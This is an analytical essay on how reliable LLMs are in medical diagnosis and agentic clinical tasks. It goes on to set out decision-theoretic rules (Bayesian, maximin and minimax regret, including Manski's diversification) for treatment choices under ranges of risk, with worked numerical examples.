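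The evidence on languages and unfamiliar questions is more encouraging. Four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* compared published questions with new ones written by experts, in two languages. Accuracy was close to perfect, with no detectable difference by source or language. Models that had only memorised published answers should have done worse on the new questions, but tests this easy leave little room for a difference to show. On the hardest questions, models from different companies also gave the same wrong answers, so a second chatbot does not provide a fully independent second opinion.

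### Leaving out information

Exam questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, but a doctor starts with a complaint and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tried to reproduce this process with 21 language models in 2025. They revealed 29 standard cases in stages, and medical students marked the answers at each stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Technology Networks reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information. But the models consistently did poorly on the earlier steps, especially listing the diagnoses worth testing for.

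Omissions are also the main danger in advice to doctors. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), experts rated the possible harm of 4,249 management options for real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Across 20 language models and four medical search tools, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A test that only checks whether each statement is true would miss them.

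Newer models are not always more careful when a case is unclear. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on 1,586 questions based on American cancer guidelines. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave unsafe recommendations, or committed to a plan too early, on about 21% of the questions. The other seven did so on 4% to 8%.

### Asking the same question many times

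Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time. If its attempts are independent, it has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of answering a question correctly ten times out of ten. But if its errors always fall on the same 5% of questions, it answers the other 95% correctly all ten times.

| | Right on one attempt | Right on all ten | Majority right in three |
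|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall at random | 95% | 60% | 99% |
| Errors always fall on the same questions | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If 10,000 patients each ask a model one question and it has a 5% error rate, about 500 get a wrong answer, whether the errors are random or fixed. When errors are random, two identical patients may get different advice, and asking three times and taking the majority answer removes most of the errors. Repeating the question doesn't help with fixed errors, which always give one kind of patient bad advice, and it makes that advice look more dependable. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) describes this second problem in small models, where consistency was a poor guide to accuracy.

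HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025, measures the variation directly. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the marking criteria (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). In worst-of-k scoring, testers collect k answers to each question and keep only the lowest score. TechRound reports that with 16 answers the worst score could be a third lower than the average. Extra answers can lower a worst-of-k score but never raise it, so a fall measured with 16 answers is not comparable with one measured with three. The tested models have since been replaced.

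More recent evidence comes from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software instead of only answering questions. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real consultations at Stanford. The agent has to search a patient's record, reach a decision, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 steps on average. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested, completed 46% of tasks on a typical run. It completed 57% at least once in three runs, but only 28% in all three.

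If those failures had fallen at random, GPT-5.5 would have completed about 85% of the tasks at least once and only 10% in all three runs. So most of its failures came from particular tasks it could not do, and a smaller share from chance. The agent rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often it left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning, or wrote the correct order in its note but never placed it. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so 46% should not be read as the current limit.

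A benchmark can also hide this variation. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs. At a common randomness setting, one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 of them, the difference involved a dose, a recorded value or the substance to be tested. Yet in 22 of the 43, the benchmark marked all five runs as "fail". With the randomness turned almost off, another small model varied its orders in only 3 of 20 tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not expect their rates to apply to other models, but a hospital could run the same check on any agent before letting it place orders.

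### Newer models and real users

OpenAI's models improved quickly on health tests during 2026. On HealthBench Professional, a version of the HealthBench test based on clinicians' questions, ChatGPT's everyday model scored 32.9 out of 100 in the March release and 38.4 in the May release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a score of 54.0 for the model that paying users received in August, and roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. In a separate comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 51.8 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra. Scores on a set of especially hard conversations rose less, from 31.5 to 36.6.

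These are all averages, so they don't show whether the worst of 16 answers also improved. The Astra system card does use a worst-case score for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model passes only if it resists every attempt. Health answers should also be scored by their worst case.

Exam experiments miss one change in conditions, which is that members of the public don't know which details matter. Nature Asia (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, led from Oxford, in which members of the public used chatbots from 2024 to assess symptoms. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave incomplete or wrong information and that the chatbots sometimes gave misleading information. They concluded that neither standard tests nor simulated patients had predicted these problems. A fixed set of test questions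 cannot reproduce these conversations, because what a patient types next depends on what the chatbot has just asked, and the model therefore partly determines its own inputs.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. The paper also cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on written cases. The service underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Making it more cautious across the board would correct the underestimates but cause more false alarms, because it distinguished poorly between the two groups.

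OpenAI has since reported progress on some of these weaknesses. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations. They had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel then compared their replies with those of several models. GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs than the physicians or older models, and it less often failed to ask for information it needed. This is a large improvement in an area where earlier chatbots had failed users. However, the panel judged the replies, not what patients did after reading them.

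A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as 3%. The study also had no comparison group.

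### Does broad training make models robust?

These results may mean that the training text of large language models already covers most of the variation that defeats narrower models. The small effects of lay wording, language and newly written questions support this reading. So does a comparison at NYU Langone, reported in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised medical tools on 100 physicians' questions. In *First, do NOHARM*, the specialised tools had outperformed the general models. The two studies used different questions and models, so they don't prove that the order has reversed, but general models can no longer be assumed to be weaker.

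The other explanation is that the models look robust because the tests vary the wrong things. A reworded exam question still contains all the necessary facts, chosen by someone who knows what to include, and it needs only one answer. The results are much less reassuring when the model has to find missing facts or place orders itself. I think the robustness is probably real for changes in how a question is phrased, but probably not for changes in who supplies the information and what the model has to do with it.

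Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical models and found that about a third had no robustness tests and another third had very limited ones. They propose that developers list the conditions each product must withstand and test it under those conditions. Their example list, for a chatbot at a pharmacy that sells non-prescription medicines, includes conversations of up to 12 turns, patients who leave out part of their history, typing errors, harmful drug combinations and questions about drugs that don't exist. If someone asks for a prescription drug, the chatbot should refuse. With such a list, a pharmacy could at least tell which customer requests the developers hadn't tested for.

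## How should one patient be treated when the risk is known only as a range?

A doctor has to choose a treatment whether the risk estimate comes from a sepsis model, a heart calculator or a chatbot. When the doctor knows only a range, and treating is better than not treating at one end but worse at the other, the choice depends on a decision rule. The three best-known rules can recommend different treatments for the same patient.

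### The treatment threshold

In another example, a patient may fall ill, and the doctor can again offer surveillance or an aggressive treatment that makes the disease milder but no less likely. The utilities below are invented, and the best outcome has a utility of 0.

| | Stays healthy | Falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 0 | −10 |
| Aggressive treatment | −1 | −6 |

If the risk of illness is *p*, surveillance has an average utility of −10*p*. Treatment has an average utility of −1 × (1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or −1 − 5*p*. Treatment's advantage is the difference, 5*p* − 1, or 5 × (*p* − 0.20). Treatment is therefore better when the risk is above 20% and surveillance is better when it is below, by 0.05 points of utility for each percentage point from that threshold.

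The threshold also depends on how the treatment works. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives a separate formula for treatments that always prevent the disease. A patient given such a treatment would score −1 whether or not they would otherwise have fallen ill, and the threshold would fall to 10%. Both formulas assume that the doctor knows the patient's utilities. The formula for treatments that only make the disease milder also assumes that treatment is better for people who would fall ill and surveillance is better for people who would not. Otherwise, one option could be better at every risk.

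### Three rules for the same patient

Now suppose the doctor knows only that the risk is between 5% and 30%. This range includes the threshold, so the doctor can't tell which option is better.

| | Average utility at 5% risk | Average utility at 30% risk | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | −0.50 | −3.00 | 0.50 |
| Treatment | −1.25 | −2.50 | 0.75 |

A Bayesian doctor assigns a subjective probability to each possible risk and picks the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by those probabilities. Only the mean risk matters here, because each option's expected utility changes linearly with the risk. With a mean of 22%, treatment has an expected utility of −2.1 and surveillance has −2.2, so the doctor treats. A doctor who is sure the risk is 22% would make the same choice as one who thinks it is either 5%, with a probability of about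 one third, or 30%, with a probability of about two thirds.

The maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald made it central to the decision theory he published in full in 1950. Whether or not the patient is treated, being ill is worse than being healthy, so both options do worst when the risk is at the top of the range. A doctor who follows maximin therefore acts as if the risk were 30%, and treats.

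Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Surveillance has its largest regret at a risk of 30%, where it is 5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.50 points worse than treatment. Treatment has its largest regret at 5%, where it is 5 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.75 points worse than surveillance. The doctor therefore chooses surveillance.

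The two regrets are proportional to the distances from the threshold to the ends of the range, so the rule favours surveillance whenever the midpoint is below the threshold. Manski proved this in general in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment* (2018). The midpoint here is 17.5%.

These results treat each possible value of the risk as a state of nature. A doctor could instead use two states, "falls ill" and "stays healthy". Manski works out both versions. With two states, surveillance has a regret of 4 if the patient falls ill and treatment has a regret of 1 if the patient stays healthy, so the minimax-regret choice switches to treatment. This is equivalent to acting as if the risk were 50%, and two-state maximin is equivalent to acting as if illness were certain. Both ignore what is known about the risk, so a doctor using either would treat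 even if good evidence put the risk at 1%. They make little sense for a doctor who has a credible range.

The results of surveillance and treatment both depend on the same unknown, the patient's risk. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives rules for cases where the average results of two treatments are uncertain for separate reasons. A planner following maximin compares the two lower bounds. A planner following minimax regret compares the worst result of each treatment with the best result of the other. Using this regret comparison for our patient would be a mistake, because it would compare surveillance at 30% risk (−3.00) with treatment at 5% risk (−1.25), and the patient can't have both risks. The regret would come out as 1.75 instead of 0.50.

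Deciding at random, with a 40% chance of treatment, would lower the maximum expected regret further, to 0.30. Few patients would want their care decided by chance, but the same reasoning can support splitting a population between two treatments.

### Where the range comes from

A range like this often comes from what economists call partial identification, where the data and the assumptions people find credible narrow a quantity only to a range, however large the sample. This happened with the patient whose calculator ignored one of her features.

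Manski's main example is life expectancy. American life tables break it down by age, sex and race, but not by blood pressure. In the tables he used, 50-year-old white men had an average of 29.7 years left and 50-year-old black men had 26.6. In survey data, 33.4% of white men and 42.6% of black men have high blood pressure. Black men with high blood pressure would have the lowest possible average if they were the 42.6% who die first, and the highest if they were the 42.6% who die last.

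| Average years left at age 50 | From the data alone | With two assumptions added |
|---|---|---|
| Black men, high blood pressure | 14.3 to 38.5 | 14.7 to 22.9 |
| Black men, no high blood pressure | 18.1 to 35.4 | 29.4 to 35.4 |
| White men, high blood pressure | 15.6 to 42.0 | 16.3 to 25.4 |
| White men, no high blood pressure | 23.8 to 36.4 | 31.9 to 36.4 |

The data alone don't even show that high blood pressure shortens life. Manski assumes that it does not lengthen life, and that white men live between 0 and 2.5 years longer than black men with the same blood pressure status. Under these assumptions, high blood pressure shortens life by at least 6.5 years in both groups.

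Black men's average is 3.1 years lower. If race accounts for at most 2.5 of those years, at least 0.6 must come from the 9.2-percentage-point difference in how common high blood pressure is, and 0.6 divided by 0.092 is about 6.5.

The same arithmetic shows how much the results depend on the 2.5-year limit. If the limit were 3 years, high blood pressure would have to shorten life by only about one year. If race made no difference, high blood pressure would have to shorten life by nearly 34 years, with averages of 41.0 and 7.3 years. Those averages are inconsistent with the data, so Manski could reject the assumption that race makes no difference. He offers the 2.5-year limit only as something a clinician might find credible, and a clinician who doubts it should also doubt the narrow ranges that depend on it.

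Assumptions about one group can also narrow the range for another. The American breast cancer calculator, which did not take alcohol into account, gave one type of 40-year-old woman a lifetime risk of 9.0%. So few women are heavy drinkers (about 3.4%) that, from the data alone, their risk could be anything from 0% to 100%. If we assume that heavy drinking does not lower the risk, and that other women's risk is at least 8%, the heavy drinkers' risk must be between 9% and 37%. The midpoint is 23%, so a woman with that range and the utilities in our table would get treatment under either maximin or minimax regret.

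Sometimes a range is enough to settle the choice without any of these rules. Manski describes a trial of six blood-pressure drugs in which some results were missing. He and Joel Horowitz calculated the range of possible success rates without assuming anything about the missing results. In patients with low levels of renin, a blood marker, diltiazem's success rate was between 66% and 76%, and no other drug could have done better than 66%. In patients with high levels, the range was 64% to 86% for atenolol and 63% to 84% for clonidine, so a doctor would still need a rule to choose between them.

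### Grading a rule that acts on an estimate

Doctors rarely work with explicit ranges and more often act as if an estimated risk were correct. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, evaluates this practice by its maximum regret. For each possible true risk, he multiplies the probability that the estimate leads to the worse option by how much worse that option is. The maximum regret is the largest of these products.

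Suppose our doctor has records of ten past patients with exactly the same risk as the new one, and treats if at least two of them fell ill.

| True risk | Better option | Chance of choosing the other | Loss if that happens | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Surveillance | 9% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 12% | Surveillance | 34% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 25% | Treatment | 24% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 30% | Treatment | 15% | 0.50 | 0.07 |

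The maximum is about 0.14, at a true risk near 12%. It would be 0.19 if the doctor treated only when at least three of the ten had fallen ill, so treating at two is the better rule. Both are much better than choosing surveillance with no data, where the maximum is 0.50, even though ten patients would be far too few for a precise estimate. No test of the patient's risk can improve on surveillance by more than 0.50 points, so a biopsy isn't worth having if its pain and complications are worse than that.

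Grading by regret can also help a doctor decide how much to rely on data from somewhat different patients. Manski's example is a woman with immune thrombocytopenia, which causes bleeding by lowering the platelet count. An emergency doctor has to judge whether her bleed is critical, using data on 5 women and 15 men whose risk may differ from the women's by up to 10 percentage points. On a scale from 0 (untreated critical bleed) to 1 (no critical bleed and no treatment), the maximum regret is 0.065 if the doctor uses only the women's data and 0.051 if the doctor counts all 20 patients equally. It falls to 0.034 if each woman counts about six times as much as each man. The inputs are illustrative, but the same calculation would work with real ones.

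Researchers usually grade risk models by measures such as mean squared error, which penalises an estimate for its distance from the true risk in either direction. Manski thinks they are wrong to do so. If our patient's true risk is 30%, an estimate of 60% is off by 30 points but does no harm, because the doctor treats anyway. An estimate of 19% is off by only 11 points, but it leads the doctor not to treat, which lowers the patient's utility by half a point.

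Manski also objects to AUROC because it compares the scores of patients already known to be ill or well, while a doctor has the score and wants to know whether the patient is ill. He goes too far in concluding that the sensitivity and specificity behind AUROC do not inform clinical decisions. They can be combined with the disease's prevalence to give the positive predictive value and the net benefit, as in the sepsis example.

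Designing a trial to limit regret can change how many patients it needs. One melanoma trial assigned 1,939 patients to either lymph node surgery or observation. Its designers accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which Manski and Aleksey Tetenov read as accepting a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. They calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret that low, if lymphedema (chronic swelling that the surgery can cause) lowers a patient's welfare by a fifth. A smaller trial would be cheaper and faster, but it would provide less information about rare side effects and which patients benefit.

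### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and said that minimax regret was not, as Manski recounts. If our patient's range were 5% to 21%, a doctor following maximin would still treat. Compared with not treating, that would leave the patient 0.05 points better off if the risk is 21%, but 0.75 points worse off if it is 5%. This imbalance doesn't affect the maximin choice, which doesn't depend on how the options compare when the risk is low.

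*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, in a broad class of treatment problems, a planner who follows maximin can do no better than ignore all the data. This is a serious objection to using maximin in medicine, where people run trials to change what doctors do.

Wald argued that a cautious rule is reasonable when nobody can supply a probability distribution. The utilities should already reflect how bad each result is, so the possibility of death or permanent disability should not be an extra reason to use such a rule. In our table, untreated illness scores −10 because it is much worse than a side effect, so a doctor who also assumes the highest possible risk is being cautious twice. Maximin is easier to justify if the patient has asked for protection against the worst case and understands what they might give up in return.

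### What minimax regret depends on

A different weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between two others, because regret compares each action with the best one available. Suppose the hospital also offers surgery that eliminates the disease risk, but every patient who has it loses 2 points.

| | Regret at 5% risk | Regret at 30% risk | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
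| Surveillance | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Treatment | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Surgery | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

The rule favoured surveillance over treatment when they were the only two options. Adding surgery makes it favour treatment, even though surgery itself ranks last, because surgery makes surveillance look worse at a risk of 30% without making treatment look any worse at 5%. A Bayesian or a follower of maximin might choose surgery, but adding it would never change how they rank the other two.

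One defence is that forgoing an effective operation is a real loss, which a doctor ought to count. That seems fair if the patient could have the surgery. It is much less convincing if the patient has refused it or the hospital can't provide it, so a doctor using this rule should remove such options before calculating regret. Even then, two hospitals with different facilities could advise the same patient differently about treatments that both offer.

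The rule also depends entirely on the ends of the range, which are often its least certain part. If the top were 36% instead of 30%, the midpoint would rise to 20.5% and the doctor would switch to treatment. Minimax regret also doesn't always give a single answer. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* shows that, when the data leave the range wide enough, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest maximum regret, and all of them sometimes choose at random.

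### Bad priors and the Bayesian reply

Bayesian decisions depend on the prior, the subjective distribution that the doctor starts with. In a 1985 textbook, the Bayesian statistician James Berger warned that an analysis can satisfy the axioms of rationality and still be "terrible in a practical sense" if the prior is poor. Our Bayesian doctor treats because the mean of the prior is 22%. With a mean of 18%, the same doctor would choose surveillance, and both priors satisfy the axioms.

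Manski cites a 1989 review by the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, which found that clinicians' judgments were consistently less accurate than statistical formulas, even when the clinicians had extra information about the patient. They concluded that clinicians should generally rely on the formula.

Manski thinks this can't be right in every case. The life table's average for all 50-year-old black men, 26.6 years, lies outside both narrower ranges above. If his assumptions hold, it is too high for every man with high blood pressure and too low for every man without it. His alternative is to ask clinicians only for limits, such as "no more than 2.5 years", and use software to work out what follows. Clinicians may find limits easier to give than a full distribution, but the 3-year example shows that a limit can matter as much as a prior.

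Bayesians can reply that nobody avoids choosing a probability. Maximin amounts to acting on a risk of 30% here, and minimax regret to acting on 17.5%, so a doctor who uses either rule should be ready to defend that number. Manski answers that acting on these numbers guarantees the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret, respectively, while acting on an arbitrary number between 5% and 30% guarantees neither. But either rule can lead to a worse decision if the doctor has real evidence about which part of the range is more likely. For example, a doctor who has seen many similar patients, and knows that their risks were mostly near 25%, would be unwise to act on 17.5%.

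Jessica Hullman argues in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* that people who refuse to write down a decision problem still judge which decisions are good, so they are assuming a decision problem without stating it. If nobody knows the right utilities, she suggests trying several and seeing whether the answer changes.

In robust Bayesian analysis, the doctor likewise checks whether all the priors that seem defensible lead to the same choice. If their means run from 21% to 28%, they all lead to treatment, and the doctor doesn't have to pick one. If the means run from 15% to 25%, some priors lead to treatment and others don't.

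Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, describe two ways to proceed when the best option depends on the prior. Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest expected utility under its least favourable prior. Both options score lowest under the prior with a mean risk of 25%, where treatment scores −2.25 and surveillance −2.50, so the doctor treats. E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one prior. Treatment and surveillance both qualify, so the doctor can discuss them with the patient.

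Gamma-maximin reduces to expected utility when the set contains only one prior, and to maximin when it contains every possible distribution between 5% and 30%. Much of the dispute between Bayesians and their critics is therefore about how many priors to allow. Machine-learning researchers call such a set of distributions an ambiguity set, and some train models against the worst distribution in it. A robust Bayesian analysis seems the best starting point for our patient, because it uses whatever the doctor knows and shows when the answer depends on a guess. It can't help much if the doctor allows so many priors that they always lead to different choices.

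### Do doctors need fine numbers at all?

Every calculation so far has needed a score for how bad each outcome is. If being ill despite treatment scored −7 instead of −6, the threshold would rise to 25%, and the Bayesian with a mean of 22% would switch to surveillance. Few patients could say confidently which score is right.

The dermatologists Sengupta and Panda argue that doctors should usually rely on ordinal rules, which use only how things rank, not their exact size. One kind is the fast-and-frugal tree, a short list of yes-or-no questions that a doctor asks in a fixed order, stopping at the first decisive answer. Researchers proposed one for deciding which patients with chest pain to admit to coronary care.

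Sengupta and Panda's main argument is that numerical optimisation is least reliable in close decisions, which are common in medicine. A doctor can only estimate how much better one option is. If the errors in that estimate follow a bell curve, the chance of picking the wrong option depends on the true advantage divided by the typical size of the error. Suppose the typical error for our patient is 0.5 points, which corresponds to misjudging the risk by ten percentage points. At a true risk of 30%, treatment is better by 0.5 points, and the doctor picks wrongly about 16% of the time. At 22%, treatment is better by only 0.1 points, and the doctor picks wrongly about 42% of the time.

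Mistakes are most likely in close decisions, but they also do the least harm there. The expected loss is 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.04 points at a risk of 22%, and 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 points at 30%. A decision is close only when the options are about equally good for the patient, even if the illness is very serious. Unstable advice can still do harm in other ways, for example if a patient loses trust in a doctor whose recommendation changes after every blood test.

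Sengupta and Panda illustrate their approach with an invented patient who has severe psoriasis, a history of alcoholism and little money. A scoring system that adds up points for effectiveness, safety, cost and convenience could recommend an expensive biologic drug that the patient can't afford. It could also recommend methotrexate, which can damage the liver, because several small advantages outweigh that danger in the total score. Under their alternative, the doctor first rules out drugs the patient can't afford, then any in a higher risk category than another available drug. Differences too small to matter clinically count as ties, which can be broken by the patient's preferences or by minimax regret.

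This is a stronger argument against careless scoring than against expected utility. A drug that the patient can't buy should never have been among the options, and convenience would not outweigh an accurate utility for liver failure. The ordinal method also has problems. Its safety step, taken literally, removes every drug outside the lowest available risk category, however much better that drug works. A small change in a test result can also move a drug from "moderate" to "high" risk and reverse the recommendation, which is the kind of instability the method is supposed to prevent.

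Ranking the four results isn't enough to settle our patient's case either. If illness despite treatment scored −9 instead of −6, the ranking would stay the same, but the threshold would be 50% and surveillance would be better over the whole range. Sengupta and Panda accept that some cases will remain unresolved. In those cases, they would have the software return both options and identify which of the patient's preferences would decide between them.

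Their paper contains no experiment, but they predict that ordinal systems will help most in close decisions and will hold up better when patients or practices change. They propose testing this by making small, realistic changes to patients' data and counting how often each kind of system reverses its recommendation.

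## How should a health system choose a policy when no probability model is agreed?

A health system decides for thousands of similar patients at once, so unlike a doctor with one patient, it can treat some and put the rest under surveillance. Manski proved that when either option could be better, a planner who wants to minimize maximum regret will always split the patients between them.

### Splitting patients between treatments

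Suppose a planner is responsible for 10,000 patients like the one whose risk of illness lies between 5% and 30%. They share the same unknown risk. As before, the regret is 0.75 points for each treated patient if the risk is 5%, and 0.50 points for each patient under surveillance if it is 30%.

A planner who treats a share *s* of the patients therefore has an average regret of 0.75*s* if the risk is 5% and 0.50 × (1 − *s*) if it is 30%. Treating more patients raises the first regret and lowers the second, so the maximum regret is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when *s* is 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50), or 40%.

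| Share treated | Regret at 5% risk | Regret at 30% risk | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

In general, the share of patients treated is surveillance's maximum regret divided by the sum of the two options' maximum regrets. If either option could be better, both maximum regrets are above zero, so the share is never 0% or 100%.

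The formula also works when two treatments have separate unknowns. In the blood-pressure trial with missing results, the success rate for patients with high renin was between 64% and 86% for atenolol and between 63% and 84% for clonidine. Giving everyone atenolol could therefore make the success rate up to 20 percentage points lower than with clonidine (84 − 64), and giving everyone clonidine could make it up to 23 points lower than with atenolol (86 − 63). If these are the only two drugs available, the planner should give clonidine to 20/43 of the patients, or 47%, which lowers the maximum regret to about 11 points.

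But a split is certain to give some patients the worse option, unless the two are exactly equal. A Bayesian planner whose mean estimate of the risk was 17.5% would put all 10,000 patients under surveillance, and would calculate that treating 40% of them loses 0.05 points per patient on average. Manski compares a planner who splits patients between the options to an investor who avoids putting all their money in one asset. However, an investor who maximises expected utility diversifies only if they are averse enough to large losses, and a Bayesian planner who adds up patients' utilities has no such aversion. The case for splitting is therefore strongest for planners who particularly want to avoid making the same mistake with everyone.

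### Learning from the split

If the planner assigns patients at random, the split also works as an experiment. The experiment adds nothing in the surveillance example, where the only unknown is the risk of illness. Treatment doesn't change that risk, so the planner could learn it by following patients under either option. Random assignment is much more useful for the blood-pressure drugs, because the planner can't learn how well clonidine works by following patients who take atenolol.

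Manski proposes recalculating the share for each new group of patients, which he calls adaptive diversification. Suppose the first year's results narrow the ranges to 70–76% for atenolol and 74–80% for clonidine. Giving everyone atenolol could then lose up to 10 points, while giving everyone clonidine could lose at most 2, so clonidine's share rises to 10/12, or 83%. Once the ranges no longer overlap, everyone gets the better drug.

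No group has to sacrifice for later patients, since each gets the split with the smallest maximum regret for that group. The experiment also covers ordinary patients. Manski notes that the treatment groups in trials for American drug approval usually have at most two or three thousand volunteers, often without other illnesses, while millions of people may go on to use the drug. Learning would be slow for a disease such as cancer, though, because the planner might split ten yearly groups before knowing how many patients in the first had survived for a decade.

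### Is it ethical to randomise ordinary care?

Medical guideline developers usually want similar patients to get similar care rather than be split between treatments, and they regard unexplained variation between doctors as a fault. Uniform care makes sense when someone knows which treatment is better. Many guidelines also grade how certain their recommendations are, but Manski points out that their developers have not formally analysed the choice as a decision under uncertainty. An influential 2011 report by the American Institute of Medicine called decision analysis promising but not yet ready for comment.

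One objection to randomising is that identical patients would get different care by chance. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* mentions this kind of unfairness as a reason policymakers may avoid it. Manski replies that nobody knows which treatment is better for these patients, a state called clinical equipoise, and that medical ethics already accepts equipoise as grounds for randomising patients in trials.

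His reply answers the charge that doctors would knowingly give some patients worse care. It doesn't address consent, because people who join a trial agree to random assignment and patients in ordinary care may not. Patients' utilities also differ, so surveillance could be clearly better for someone who particularly fears side effects, even if the planner can't tell which option is better overall. A fair scheme would have to let such patients choose.

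Manski suggests trying adaptive diversification in centrally run systems, such as Britain's National Health Service or the American military's health system. In other systems, he accepts that doctors may refuse to randomise. Guidelines there could at least stop discouraging variation in treatment when doctors interpret the same uncertain evidence differently, though he is not sure that they should encourage it. Such variation would limit the damage from a shared mistake, but it would provide less information about which treatment works better than random assignment would. If doctors give aggressive treatment mostly to sicker patients, those patients may do worse than others even if the treatment helps.

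### Choosing from trial results

Many health systems adopt a new treatment only if a trial finds a statistically significant advantage over the old one. Manski instead favours the empirical success rule, which picks whichever treatment did better in the trial, by any margin. He cites work by the economist Jörg Stoye showing that, with two treatments and a trial of moderate size, this rule exactly or nearly minimises maximum regret in many common settings.

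Suppose a new drug cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%, and a trial gives each drug to 100 people. The new drug will do better in about 92% of such trials, but its advantage will be significant at the usual 5% level in only about 30%. Choosing the worse drug lowers the cure rate by ten percentage points, so the expected regret is 0.8 points for the empirical success rule and 7 points for the significance test. If the new drug is ten points worse instead, the expected regret is still 0.8 points for the empirical success rule and almost zero for the test.

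The test therefore strongly favours the old treatment. That may be reasonable if the new drug could have unknown long-term harms or switching is expensive, but a planner can weigh the possible harms and the expense directly, and a 5% significance level would reflect them only by coincidence.

Planners can also use regret to choose a trial's size, as in the melanoma example. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov call a rule near-optimal if its expected result is within a chosen margin of the best treatment's, whatever the true success rates are. With the empirical success rule, the maximum regret is about 0.17 times the standard error of the difference between the two groups (the typical size of the trial's random error). If success rates are near 50%, about 145 patients per group are enough to keep the maximum regret to one percentage point.

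A conventional trial needs about 1,570 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. If the true difference is five points, the 20% chance of missing it also gives a regret of one point. If the true difference is three points, the test fails to detect it about 61% of the time, and the regret is 1.8 points. The conventional trial therefore has a higher maximum regret than the small trial without a significance test, even though it is almost eleven times as large. If the planner applied the empirical success rule to the large trial instead, its maximum regret would be 0.3 points.

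A weakness of the empirical success rule is that one patient's outcome can change everyone's treatment. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a treatment that helped 100 patients and harmed 99 to the same degree. The rule would treat the whole population, but if one success had been a failure, it would treat nobody. With so few patients, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 43% to 57%, so the mistake could be large.

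One proposal is to minimise the largest average squared regret, since squaring penalises large losses more heavily. Under the resulting rule, the share of the population treated is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.46*t*)), where *t* is the estimated benefit divided by its standard error. In the example, this share is 54%, or 46% if one success becomes a failure.

This protection also raises average regret. If the true benefit is one point and the trial's standard error is one point, the empirical success rule treats nobody in 16% of trials and loses the whole point in each, so its average regret is 0.16 points. The rule from Kitagawa and colleagues loses more than 0.95 points in only 1.4% of trials, but its average regret is 0.21 points.

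### When the trial patients are different

Even a very large trial can leave a health system unsure, because the system's own patients may respond differently. Suppose a huge foreign trial finds that a new policy raises the cure rate by 2 percentage points, and experts think the effect at home could differ by up to 5 points in either direction. The effect at home is then between −3 and +7 points. Under Manski's formula, the health system would give the new policy to 7/10 of its patients.

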